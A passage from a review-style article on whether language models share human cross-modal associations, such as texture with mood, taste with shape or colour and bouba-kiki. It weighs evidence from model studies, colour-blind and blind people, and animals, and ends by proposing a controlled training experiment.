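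*Visuo-Tactile Feedback with Hand Outline Styles for Modulating Affective Roughness Perception* (2025) found a similar pattern with eight vibrations. On scales where 0 is neutral, the three roughest vibrations averaged between −1.9 and −1.2 for valence and between 1.5 and 1.8 for arousal. The four smoothest averaged between 0.6 and 2.1 for valence. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 2.4.

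People also match textures with colours and tastes, though less consistently. Nakatani and Spence cite one study in which people matched soft materials with pink and yellow, and another in which they matched softness with green. People link crispness with saltiness, perhaps because most crisps are salted.

*Sweet Is Soft, Bitter Is Rough* (2026) argues that taste and touch share an emotional structure. It reanalyses two sets of ratings. In one, 30 people rated four tastes on ten emotional adjectives, and in the other, 27 other people rated four textures on twenty. In both sets, the main differences were in valence and arousal. With one set laid over the other, sweet fell closest to smooth and soft, sour to smooth and hard, salty to rough and hard, and bitter to rough and soft.

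The distances between the tastes correlated with the distances between the textures at .90 (p = .04). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four textures can be paired with four tastes in only 24 ways, making the lowest possible p-value 1/24, about .04. If the analysis first chose the best-fitting pairing and then tested it, almost any data would give this p-value. Also, nobody in either group matched a taste with a texture. All the questions were about emotion, so a shared emotional structure was likely to appear.

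Nakatani and Spence describe a tasting experiment that points to a different pairing. Slocombe and colleagues found that food with a rough surface tasted more sour than food with a smooth one, while bitterness did not change reliably. They suggested that the rough surface felt unpleasant, which strengthened an unpleasant taste. But they did not ask participants how pleasant the food was, and their suggestion doesn't account for the bitterness result, since bitterness is also unpleasant.

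### Tests of touch in models

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models match textures with moods the way people do. Studies of models and touch, vibration, materials or fabrics have addressed other questions.

*Touched by ChatGPT* (2025) is the closest in aim. It tests whether people can understand touch signals that ChatGPT generates to express emotions, such as anger and calm, or gestures, such as a pat. People guess the emotion or gesture and rate the signal's valence and arousal. An angry touch can differ from a calm one in force and rhythm, so ChatGPT could succeed without linking emotion to surface texture.

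*HapticLLaMA* (2025) describes a model that writes captions for vibrations, including emotional captions such as "anxious". Its developers trained it on such captions, so it learned the link between vibration and emotion directly. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities* (2025), Wijntjes and Zhao had GPT-4o and 18 people pick the odd one out among pictures of one shape in different materials. The task didn't involve mood. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested models on emotion but didn't isolate texture. The models' ratings of the feelings that pictures evoke correlated with people's at more than .75, though results were weaker for arousal.

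### Guessing a fabric from its feel

The most detailed evidence on touch comes from *TouchAI* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a text-embedding model could identify fabrics from people's descriptions. Forty participants felt two fabrics inside a black box and described aloud how one, the target, differed from the other, the reference. The system then had to pick the target from 20 fabrics, given the description and the identity of the reference.

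The system used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to make an embedding of a written description of each fabric. After each comparison, it combined the reference fabric's embedding with that of the participant's words:

prediction = reference + 2 × (participant's words / length of that embedding)

It then guessed the fabric whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the result. After a wrong guess, the participant compared the target with the guessed fabric, and the system tried again, up to a planned limit of five guesses.

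The system found the target in 18 of 80 rounds, or 22.5%. If it had guessed at random each time among the 19 fabrics other than the reference, its chance of success within five guesses would have been:

1 − (18/19)⁵ = .237

So overall it did no better than chance. Two of the 18 successes apparently took more than five guesses, and without them the rate is 20%. Each fabric was the target four times:

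| Times found | Fabrics |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Silk satin |
| 2 of 4 | Plain linen, Melton wool, viscose batiste, nylon taffeta, cattle leather |
| 1 of 4 | Linen twill, silk crepon, plain cupro, cupro charmeuse |
| 0 of 4 | Cotton denim, cotton corduroy, wool houndstooth, viscose satin-stripe organza, polyester organza, triple-layer polyester knit, ultralight nylon, non-woven polypropylene, faux leather, faux rabbit fur |

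Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model represents some fabrics much better than others. They suggest that writers often mention how silk feels but rarely describe the feel of denim. With only four rounds per fabric, however, chance could produce much of this pattern. A system guessing at random would have a .763⁴ = .34 chance of missing a given fabric in all four rounds, so it would never find about seven of the 20 fabrics, compared with ten in the study. In about 6% of such experiments, it would find at least one fabric in all four rounds.

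Response bias may also have helped the system identify silk satin. It guessed plain linen, silk crepon and silk satin especially often, and a system that often guesses silk satin will often be right when silk satin is the target, whatever the participant says.

Comparing whole sets of fabrics gives somewhat better evidence that the model has some relevant knowledge. Participants rated how similar each wrong guess felt to the target, and their ratings for 137 pairs of fabrics correlated at .44 with the similarities between the model's embeddings. On average, 30% of a fabric's three closest matches were the same for people and the model, compared with about 16% by chance.

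The model tended to group fabrics by fibre, whereas people found silk satin and viscose batiste very similar despite their different fibres. Zhong and colleagues see this as a sign that the model lacks a "touch space". But the written descriptions also covered each fabric's material and uses, and those of the two silks shared a sentence about silk coming from moths. Embeddings of these texts would group the silks together even if the model represented their feel accurately. Descriptions limited to tactile qualities would be a fairer test.

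The formula may have caused further errors. "Much less coarse than this one" contains the word "coarse", so its embedding may lie close to descriptions of coarse fabrics, and adding it to the reference could move the prediction the wrong way. A chat model that reads the whole comparison might avoid this mistake, so the low success rate is weak evidence about such models.

To explain the poor result, Zhong and colleagues counted words in two text collections commonly used to train models. Colour words made up 0.15% of the words from Wikipedia articles and 0.04% of those from novels, while words from the fabrics' names made up only 0.0033% and 0.0018%. The text rarely names these fabrics, but the counts don't show whether it rarely describes touch, because they exclude words such as "soft", "rough" and "smooth".

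### Matching tastes with shapes and colours

Nakatani and Spence cite a 2024 study in which Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in English, Spanish and Japanese, how the five basic tastes correspond to shapes and colours. Six experiments covered round and angular shapes, and another six covered eleven colours. Both sets used ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o.

| Taste | Shape | Colour (ChatGPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
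| Sweet | Round | Pink |
| Umami | Round | Red |
| Sour | Angular | Yellow |
| Salty | Angular | White or blue |
| Bitter | Angular | Black |

Both versions of ChatGPT linked tastes with shapes, but the links were stronger in ChatGPT-4o, and in English and Spanish than in Japanese. Only ChatGPT-4o generally reproduced the human pattern for colours.

The shape results are more informative than the colour results, because a model could match sour with yellow just by knowing that lemons are both. No food links sweetness with roundness or bitterness with angularity as obviously. But the model may have learned these matches from the many studies psychologists have published on taste and shape. Nakatani and Spence note that a small study of the Himba of rural Namibia did not find the link between roundness and sweetness. A model that gave the usual answer when asked about the Himba would be repeating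 the common finding rather than predicting how a particular group responds.

ChatGPT-4o's answers also varied less than people's and differed more between tastes, much like the over-certain answers in the colour tasks. Low variation can make an effect look stronger than it is. For example, if people rate sweet as two points rounder than bitter with a standard deviation of 2, the standardised difference is 2/2 = 1. If a model gives the same two-point difference with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised difference is 2/0.5 = 4.

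Image generators reproduce fewer of the colour matches. *Color-taste associations for food in text-to-image models* (2025) found that generated pictures of food associated bitterness with black and saltiness with blue, but the links between sweetness and red and between sourness and yellow varied by food. Pictures of sweet foods contained less red when the prompt called the food bitter. This is more useful evidence than the colour of any single picture, because only the taste word changed.

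### Scent, music and the sound of instruments

Matching may depend on whether a model sees the alternatives side by side. Imschloss, Sarstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in sensory service research*, based a test of GPT-4o on an experiment in a gift shop. There, customers were more satisfied when the scent and the music were both relaxing (lavender and slow music) or both stimulating (grapefruit and fast music). GPT-4o read a description of one shop at a time and rated a customer's satisfaction from 1 to 7:

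| Music | Lavender | Grapefruit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | 5 | 5 |
| None | 5 | 4 |

The scent made no difference to the scores with either slow or fast music. If matching mattered, lavender should have scored higher with slow music and grapefruit with fast music. But when GPT-4o compared a matching shop with a mismatched one in the same prompt, it preferred the matching one and said that the scent and music worked together.

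The model therefore had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when judging a single shop. Separate judgments match the original experiment more closely, because each customer experienced only one combination. A prompt that presents two shops differing only in scent also suggests that the answer should depend on scent. A test of brand logos gave a similar result. GPT-4o rated a blue logo as only slightly more competent than a red one when it saw them separately (4 against 3), and mentioned the meanings of the colours only when it saw both together.

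"Bouba" and "kiki" were the exception, as GPT-4o matched them with the expected shapes in both kinds of prompt. It also named the effect, so it may have recalled the published result. Imschloss and colleagues report individual replies rather than averages over many runs, so the reliability of small differences is unknown.

A larger study, *The language of sounds unheard* (Siedenburg and Saitis, 2023), tested words from touch and taste that people also use for sound. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate low, middle and high notes on eight orchestral instruments, using 20 scales such as "smooth, singing, sweet" and "raspy, grainy, gravelly". They gave it only the instrument's name and register, and repeated the prompt in 50 separate chats for each instrument. The human ratings for comparison came from 540 people who had heard the notes.

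ChatGPT's average ratings correlated reliably with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. The correlation was .86 for "deep, thick, heavy" and .81 for "sparkling, brilliant, bright". The human ratings appeared after the model's training data ended, so ChatGPT cannot have memorised them. Its ratings may simply reflect general knowledge, such as that a low note on a tuba sounds deep.

ChatGPT's ratings agreed with people's on many individual scales, but the scales did not relate to one another in the same way. Siedenburg and Saitis used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain many ratings. Three dimensions were enough for both people's ratings and ChatGPT's, but the two sets of dimensions did not match (r = −.07).

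Unlike in the taste experiments, the model's answers varied about as much as people's. The typical correlation between two chats was .26, compared with .20 between two people. But on "brassy, metallic", the chats correlated at .72 while people hardly agreed. How much a model's answers vary evidently depends on the question, and probably also on settings such as temperature.

### Pleasantness as the common link

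The emotional associations of words could explain how a model matches textures with moods without having felt either. Raters in an earlier study gave the word "rough" an average valence of 3.68 and "smooth" 6.42, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Suppose "gloomy" has a valence of 3 and "cheerful" one of 8. A program that pairs words with the closest valence will match "rough" with "gloomy" (a difference of 0.68, against 4.32 for "cheerful") and "smooth" with "cheerful" (1.58 against 3.42). The program needs only one number per word, which it could learn from which words appear together in text.

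Text-only models represent valence. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 for thousands of emotional words in English and Chinese, and found that the words were arranged by valence and arousal in both languages. Because the method used each word's emotion category to build its map of the words, the arrangement may look neater than it is in the models.

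People's answers to word-based questions also fit this explanation. In *The Meanings of Synesthetic Metaphors Closely Align With Crossmodal Correspondences*, the source of the valence figures above, Mori and Akita (2026) asked one group what kind of sound "a soft sound" is and another what kind of sound matches "a soft touch". Across 60 such phrases, the two groups' average ratings correlated at .89. On scales with clearly positive and negative ends, such as "rough" to "smooth", the correlation was .93. Both groups responded to words, so their answers may reveal more about language than about touch.

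Pleasantness probably doesn't fully explain these matches, even in people. Nakatani and Spence describe a program that used measurements from an electronic nose, a device that analyses the chemistry of smells. The program could predict how angular, high-pitched or smooth people would judge a smell to be, but not how pleasant. Those matches may therefore depend on something other than pleasantness. The timbre study adds a little evidence, because ChatGPT agreed reliably with people on the less obviously emotional "hollow" and "woody", but not on "smooth, singing, sweet", a scale made of pleasant words.

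Researchers could test the explanation by having a text-only model and a group of people rate how well many textures fit many moods, and then removing the part that word valence predicts. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's and people's ratings, *a* the correlation of the model's ratings with the match predicted from valence, and *b* the same for people's ratings. The correlation that remains is:

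(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If *a* is .75 and *b* is .80, pleasantness words would explain all the agreement at an *r* of .60, because .75 × .80 = .60. At an *r* of .80, a correlation of about .50 would remain after controlling for pleasantness, which would be evidence against pleasantness as the only link. The model might still have used other information from text, such as arousal or common phrases, so researchers would need to control for those too.

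A more direct test would be to remove the direction in the model's embeddings that separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones, then ask the questions again. If the model no longer distinguished pleasant words from unpleasant ones but still matched rough textures with gloomy moods, the match could not depend on that direction.

The idea that pleasantness words are enough would also be wrong if a text-only model rated the valence of texture and mood words accurately but still failed to match them as people do. As the service study shows, a failure with one texture at a time might only mean that the format did not elicit what the model had learned, so researchers should also present the textures in pairs.

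## Do the associations come from text or from perception?

Llama 3.3 learned from text without pictures or recordings, yet it agreed with most readers on about two-thirds of Zhao's pairs of invented words. Results of this kind invite an argument with three premises:

1. The model learned only from text.
2. The model shows the association.
3. The model is not reciting descriptions of the effect.

If all three are true, a model can acquire the association from text alone. That would not show whether people also acquire it from language.

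### How well the premises hold

The first premise excludes most of the models in these studies, because GPT-4 and its successors accept images. It leaves GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and small encoders such as MPNet. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that chat models may also learn indirectly from human perception, because the people who write or rate answers to refine them may draw on what they have seen and felt. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because the refinement method penalises a model for moving far from what it learned from text.

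Text on web pages also includes colour codes, phonetic transcriptions and tables of frequencies. A model that learns from these still learns only from text, but some of that text records measurements of light and sound.

The second premise holds only in a weak form. Llama's agreement with readers is well below the rate at which English listeners match "bouba" and "kiki", and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced only some of the usual links between speech sounds and size. These results show at most that text is enough to produce a modest tendency toward human-like associations.

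The third premise is the weakest. Even with new pseudowords, a model may be applying a rule from a linguistics textbook. Text would still be enough in that case, but the text would be a scientist's report of what people do. The more interesting claim is that ordinary language, written by people who weren't thinking about sound symbolism, contains the pattern. The best support for this claim comes from MPNet, which separated "sharp" from "round" pseudowords almost as well as CLIP. MPNet only turns phrases into embeddings, so it is unlikely to have used an explicit rule.

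### Text written by people who perceive

Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that people get the association from language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the training text of models like GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. A pattern too faint for a child to notice in a few years of conversation might be clear in that much text. A child also has other ways of learning the association, such as listening to things roll and fall.

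A common reply to the argument is that people with senses wrote the text. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* takes up this view from Akira Utsumi, who suggests that language is a realisation of experiences in the world. On this view, the statistics that a language model learns include knowledge that writers gained by looking, touching and listening.

This reply is consistent with the premises, which concern only what the model received, but it limits what the conclusion can prove. If a text-only model links *m* with roundness, then a learner can acquire the link without perceiving anything, provided that people who do perceive have written enough. Without those people, the link might never have arisen. Experiments are needed to determine how much of perception gets into writing.

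### Colours and tones from a written record

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the human perceptual world can be reconstructed from language. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received only text descriptions of the stimuli, such as a frequency or a colour code. Each prompt included three pairs with human ratings as examples, and each model rated every pair ten times.

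| Domain | Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | .89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | .84 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | GPT-4 | .57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | .54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | .42 |

Some of the lower figures are closer than others to the ceiling set by agreement among human raters. GPT-4's .57 for consonants is close to that ceiling, because two halves of the raters agreed at only .63. For pitch, the two halves agreed at .95.

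The ratings for pitch also had the right structure. Musicians count pitch in semitones, and a tone of frequency *f* has the number:

p = 12 × log₂(f / 440) + 69

Middle C, at about 262 Hz, is number 60, and the C above it, at about 523 Hz, is number 72. The two notes are an octave (12 semitones) apart, and Western listeners hear them as more alike than many pairs of notes that are closer together. The models' similarity ratings likewise fell as the notes got farther apart but rose again at exactly 12 semitones.

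Marjieh and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity ratings into a map by placing similar items near each other. GPT-3's ratings of the tones formed a spiral. Notes rise along the coil, and each note sits directly above the one 12 semitones below it. Psychologists had long used the same spiral to describe human hearing. GPT-4's colour ratings formed the colour wheel. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so its spiral fits the first premise better than GPT-4's wheel does.

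The numbers in the prompts may have made some of these tasks easy. The eight tones in the loudness test ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a program could rank the pairs sensibly by subtracting one figure from the other. For pitch, a model could divide the two frequencies and recall from music theory that a ratio of two is an octave. GPT-4 mentioned octaves when it explained 10 of its 13 ratings for pairs an octave apart. As a control, the experimenters shifted every tone slightly away from its standard note, and GPT-4's correlation rose to .95. The model therefore did not depend on a stored table of notes, but it could still have calculated the frequency ratios.

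Colour is the better case, because Marjieh and colleagues also replaced the codes with other descriptions:

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Colour codes | .84 |
| Colour names, such as "amber" | .79 |
| Pictures of the two colours | .77 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | .53 |

With names there is nothing to calculate, and the correlation hardly fell. Even lists of associations were enough to recover part of the structure.

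Pictures gave no advantage over names or codes. But this comparison varied only the prompt, and GPT-4 had already learned from pictures in training. The test with pictures also used a single rating per pair and no examples. GPT-4's improvement over the average of the two earlier models is more relevant to the effect of training. If training on images had caused the improvement, colour should have improved most. Instead, the gain was .15 for colour, .16 for pitch and taste, and .14 for consonants, while loudness and timbre did not improve. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to richer training on text, which seems the most likely explanation.

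Another test looked at colour names in two languages. Russian speakers use separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Given the same colour codes and a Russian prompt, GPT-4 divided the blues in a similar way, and so did GPT-3.5, which was not trained on images. GPT-4 did worse when the experimenters wrote the colours in notations that are rarer on the web, so its knowledge evidently depends partly on the codes in web pages.

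These ratings all compare stimuli within one sense, so none measures a cross-modal correspondence. But many correspondences match two orderings, such as low to high pitch and dark to bright. A model that has recovered both orderings from text only needs to learn which end of one goes with which end of the other.

### Features that text conveys badly

Text conveys some features much better than others. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, and covered seven features not tied to a particular sense (such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is), six senses, and actions with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it or through actions with the torso.

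The researchers asked whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person does. With four models and 18 features, there were 72 comparisons:

| Kind of feature | Comparisons in which the model agreed no less well |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

All six successes with sensory and motor features came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare whole sets of features, and found a less even decline. In OpenAI's models, agreement was only slightly lower for sensory features than for the first group, but much lower for motor features. In Google's models, agreement was much lower for sensory features than for the first group, and did not differ reliably between sensory and motor features.

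The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from what "you" experience to what "human beings" experience. The test therefore measures what a model can report about human experience, and so addresses only the weakest of the three claims about having a correspondence. Still, a model that lacks information about which things people handle or smell has little basis for matching across senses. The survey also fits the idea that feelings link different senses. GPT-4's pleasantness ratings correlated with people's at .93, and pleasantness could connect a rough surface with a gloomy mood.

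Xu and colleagues also examined what visual training adds by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images, with their predecessors GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. If images helped, the newer models should have improved most on features closely related to vision. How closely a feature relates to vision explained 70% of the variation in the gains for OpenAI's models and 26% for Google's. For concreteness, which is closely related to vision, the correlation with human ratings rose from .71 in GPT-3.5 to .93 in GPT-4. For dominance (how much control a word makes people feel), it rose only from .62 to .63.

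However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, including its size and training text. These differences might also help most with concrete, visible things, which would produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of visual training. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their general finding about the senses. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, this result is also evidence against a special role for images.

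Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tried to reduce this problem by comparing models of more similar size. They took 3,611 words from one of the same surveys and had four OpenAI models rate how strongly people experience what each word refers to through each of the six senses. GPT-3.5 accepts only text, GPT-4 also accepts images, and the two versions of GPT-4o accept text, images and sound. The table gives the correlations between the models' ratings and people's.

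| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | .36 | .33 | .69 | .44 | .70 |
| Hearing | .54 | .63 | .71 | .69 | .78 |
| Touch | −.10 | .38 | .70 | .60 | .76 |
| Taste | .39 | .40 | .47 | .48 | .47 |
| Smell | .26 | .45 | .57 | .58 | .56 |
| Inner bodily sensations | .55 | .55 | .66 | .73 | .71 |

GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on sound, even though it accepts sound, and it did much worse on vision. Of the two smaller models, the one that accepts images was no better on vision than the one that doesn't, though it was far better on touch. These results don't show that accepting more kinds of input brings a model closer to people in the corresponding senses. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the match in size between the compared models is a guess. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also both accept images, so comparing them can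 show whether more multimodal training helps, but not what a model would know without any.

The last column also makes the models look better than they are. It compares two groups of ten people with each other, while the models' ratings are compared with the average of everyone, which is less noisy. The Spearman-Brown correction raises the human figure from .47 to about .64 for taste and from .70 to about .82 for vision. After this correction, GPT-4 no longer appears to match people on these two senses.

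### Colour-blind people, painters and GPT

In *Statistical or embodied* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested the same question by comparing GPT-3.5 with people who differ in their experience of colour: adults with normal colour vision, colour-blind adults and painters. Participants matched 12 colours with words that have no standard colour, such as "physics", the numbers from one to five, and invented words. They also explained familiar colour metaphors ("they were on red alert") and new ones ("it was a very pink party").

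According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do*, the survey included more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men. The researchers also put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. In both groups of men, 20% to 40% chose the same colour for a given word, compared with about 8% if they chose at random. The two groups' associations were very similar, and both most often matched "math" with blue and the invented word "gricker" with grey.

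In the metaphor task, painters were more likely than any other group to understand new metaphors by drawing on their experience of colour. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually "see" red*, reports that they also interpreted the new metaphors correctly more often. The researchers suggest this may be because painters work with pigments, but people who choose to paint may also have already thought more about colour and metaphor.

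GPT-3.5 gave very consistent answers, but they often differed from people's. Like people, it chose blue for "math", but it overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". It often gave incoherent answers when asked for the opposite of its own associations, and it had trouble with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". It reasonably explained the pink party by saying that pink often goes with happiness, love and kindness. But overall, its explanations referred to sensory experience less often than people's did.

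Nadler and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a lot from statistics but that experience also matters. They reason partly that if colour-blind men had learned about colour only from language, they should have answered more like GPT than like men with normal vision. But most colour-blind people see some colours, and they all have feelings and hear sounds, so they don't learn from language alone. Guilbeault makes this point himself in an AIhub interview, *Statistical or embodied* (2026), where he calls it an oversimplification to treat colour-blind people's answers as mere statistics. The two groups of men also share a language, a culture and probably many everyday habits, any of which could make them resemble each other more than they resemble a language model.

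Another problem is that some of the invented words resemble real ones. Guilbeault notes that "blodomer", for example, looks like "blood". "Gricker" begins with the same two letters as both "grey" and "green". People and GPT may both have relied on such resemblances but picked different real words, in which case their disagreement would have little to do with seeing colour.

The strongest objection is that the study tested one model, which was already old when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5's trouble with opposites and unfamiliar metaphors may be a weakness in reasoning that later models have overcome. Mukherjee and colleagues found close agreement between people and GPT-4, but GPT-4 accepts images, so their result can't show whether a stronger model could succeed from text alone. Testing a recent text-only model would better show whether GPT-3.5 failed because it had never seen colour or because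 it was a weak model. Although the study is good evidence about GPT-3.5 and the four groups' habits, it provides little evidence of a permanent limit on learning from text.

### Infants and animals

Testing subjects who cannot read is a more direct way to find out whether the bouba-kiki effect requires text. Toddlers of two and a half match speech sounds with shapes, but they already know some language. The evidence from infants conflicts. *Sound symbolic congruency detection in humans but not in great apes* (Margiotoudi, Allritz and colleagues, 2019) describes one study in which four-month-olds looked longer at mismatched sounds and shapes, and another that found no effect at five and six months. A later analysis of the combined evidence did not settle the question. Even a clear effect at four months could be learned, because infants have heard a great deal of speech by then.

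Chicks can walk and make choices within hours of hatching. In *Matching sounds to shapes*, Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026) trained 42 three-day-old chicks to find food behind a panel showing a shape with both round and spiky edges. The chicks then chose between a panel with a round shape and one with a spiky shape while a loudspeaker repeated "bouba" or "kiki". They received no food in these trials, so they were not trained to match either sound to a shape.

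The chicks chose the round shape on 66% of trials with "bouba" and 44% with "kiki". A separate group of 29 chicks, which heard silence or classical music, chose it on 58% of trials. Chicks therefore tend to prefer round shapes even without either word, and each word moved their choices in the direction people would expect.

A second experiment used 40 chicks less than a day old, which had lived alone and received no training with food. Of those that heard "bouba", 80% went to the round shape first, compared with 25% of those that heard "kiki". On average, chicks that heard "bouba" spent 200 seconds at the round shape and 58 at the spiky one, while those that heard "kiki" spent 144 seconds at the spiky shape and 44 at the round one.

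These chicks had learned nothing from text and had almost no experience of objects that roll or break, so neither text nor long experience is necessary for this match, at least in chickens. The experiments used only two words, which differ in many ways, so they can't show which property of the sound mattered. Loconsole and colleagues mention evidence that the two words arouse people to different degrees. If the same is true of chicks, they may have matched a more exciting sound with a more exciting shape, without linking any particular frequency to curves.

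Great apes showed no effect in two studies, which is puzzling because they are much closer relatives of humans than chickens are. Margiotoudi and colleagues played pseudowords to six chimpanzees and two gorillas, which then chose between an angular and a curved shape on a touchscreen. People who did a similar task, with instructions to match the shapes to the sounds, gave the congruent answer 71% of the time. A later study, *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, tested a bonobo that had learned to match words with pictures and also found no spontaneous effect.

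Loconsole and colleagues doubt that apes lack a tendency that birds and humans share, and they suspect the methods of the earlier ape experiments. Those experiments gave rewards at random, which may have discouraged the apes from attending to the sounds. The bonobo, Kanzi, already knew up to 500 pairs of sounds and pictures, which could have influenced his choices.

Two reports from later in 2026 support this suspicion. *Monkeys Show a Strange Language Quirk We Thought Was Unique to Humans* (Cockerill, 2026) describes an experiment by Loconsole and colleagues with nine macaques in Singapore. It used the same method as the chick experiments, but with food under cups instead of behind panels. The odds of choosing the round shape were nearly six times higher with "bouba" than with "kiki". The same odds ratio was about 2.5 for the trained chicks and 12 for the newly hatched ones. The sample of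 nine monkeys is small, as is the sample of eight apes.

Dogs may show the effect too. *Dogs Seem to Agree With Humans That 'Bouba' Is Round* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that Eleonora Biffi and colleagues tracked the heads of 70 dogs while the two shapes appeared on screens and a voice repeated one of the words. The dogs looked more at the expected shape. The owners of 19 dogs listened to rock music through headphones so that they couldn't give hints. But pet dogs have heard human speech all their lives, so they are weaker evidence than chicks on whether the match has to be learned.

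The results from animals are compatible with the argument that text is enough for a model. An inherited tendency could have made people slightly more likely to keep using words like "balloon" for round things. Over many generations, this would leave a pattern in the vocabulary that a language model could learn from text. People may also learn from the vocabulary, in addition to any inherited tendency. *The shape of a kiki* (2026), a study of the figures that people produce for pseudowords, finds that English statistics may explain part of the effect, but that the effect also extends to speech sounds that are infrequent in English. This suggests an origin deeper than English statistics, although a rare sound can acquire the associations of a common sound that it closely resembles.

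### Blind people

Blind people's judgments help separate vision from the other possible sources. *Sound symbolism in sighted and blind* (Bottini, Barilari and Collignon, 2019) compared adults blind since early life with sighted adults. Both groups clearly matched speech sounds with shapes, so the match does not require sight. Their patterns of answers differed somewhat, mostly because the outlines of printed letters influenced only the sighted. Braille letters are made of dots and have no round or spiky outlines. But blind people know shapes by touch and hear what objects sound like, so this finding does not show that language alone produces the effect.

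Blind people are much closer to the position of a text-only model when it comes to colour, because colour can't be touched or heard. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain-imaging research, reviewed by Yanchao Bi, that found colour knowledge derived from language in both sighted people and people blind from birth. Sighted people also had a second representation derived from the senses. If this is right, sighted people's colour knowledge comes from both language and perception.

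Language can also give blind people an understanding of visual metaphors. The first experiment in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* found no difference between blind and sighted participants. The expressions were conventional, though, so participants may have learned them as fixed phrases, as a model can learn "green with envy". Blind people also learn language in conversation, and they have bodies and feelings. The result makes it more plausible that language can transmit knowledge of colour, but it doesn't prove that written text alone can.

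### An experiment that would settle more

Comparisons between existing models leave too many differences uncontrolled. Researchers could avoid this by training several versions of one model from scratch, with the same design, size, tokeniser and text. The text would include the captions of a large collection of pictures. One version would receive only the text. Another would also receive the pictures, each with its own caption. A third would receive the same pictures with the captions shuffled, which requires as much processing but gives no information about what the words refer to. The collection should exclude pictures with visible writing, because these would reveal the shapes of letters.

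Before training, the researchers would remove every description of sound symbolism from the text, including general remarks such as that *m* sounds soft. A search for "bouba" would miss most of these, so they would also need a trained classifier to find paraphrases. To check for missed descriptions, they could ask the trained models who invented "takete" or what psychologists call the effect. A model can't infer these facts from an association between "takete" and spiky shapes, so a correct answer would mean that some descriptions had remained in the text. They would train a fourth version on the complete text, without pictures.

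The test would use new pseudowords that do not resemble real words, each rated by people. If the text-only version agreed with people on 66% of word pairs and the version with pictures on 70%, the researchers would need about 2,100 pairs for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both models judged the same pairs. Zhao's comparison of models used 440. The researchers should also train each version several times from different random starting points, because two training runs of the same version can differ by a few percentage points. They should include ordinary adjectives to check that the models can do the task at all.

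| Text only, descriptions removed | Pictures added, descriptions removed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Equally strong | Ordinary text is enough, and pictures add nothing detectable |
| Association | Stronger | Text supplies part of the association, and pictures strengthen it |
| None | Association | Pictures are needed, at least with this amount of text |
| None | None | Depends on the version with complete text |

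In the last case, an association in the version trained on complete text would suggest that earlier models had learned it from descriptions of the effect. If that version also showed no association, the models would be too weak or the test too insensitive to support any conclusion. A gain from pictures could be attributed to information about the world only if the version with shuffled captions did not show the same gain. Because removing any text might weaken a model, the researchers should also train a version with an equal amount of unrelated text removed.

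If the text-only version did show the association, researchers could test whether it came from the vocabulary by giving every root word in the training text the spelling of another word chosen at random. "Balloon" might become "cactus" everywhere, and "cactus" might become "ticket". The text would still contain the same information about which things go together, but a word's spelling would no longer hint at its meaning. If the association then disappeared, the model must have learned it from the forms of ordinary words.

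Pictures contain no sound, which is half of what a person perceives in the original task. If the bouba-kiki effect depends on the noises that round and spiky objects make, adding pictures might change nothing even though perception matters a great deal. A complete experiment would therefore include a model trained on videos with their natural sound. Researchers would test it with both recorded and written pseudowords to see whether it relies more than existing speech models do on the acoustic cues that people use.

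## What the results show about grounding

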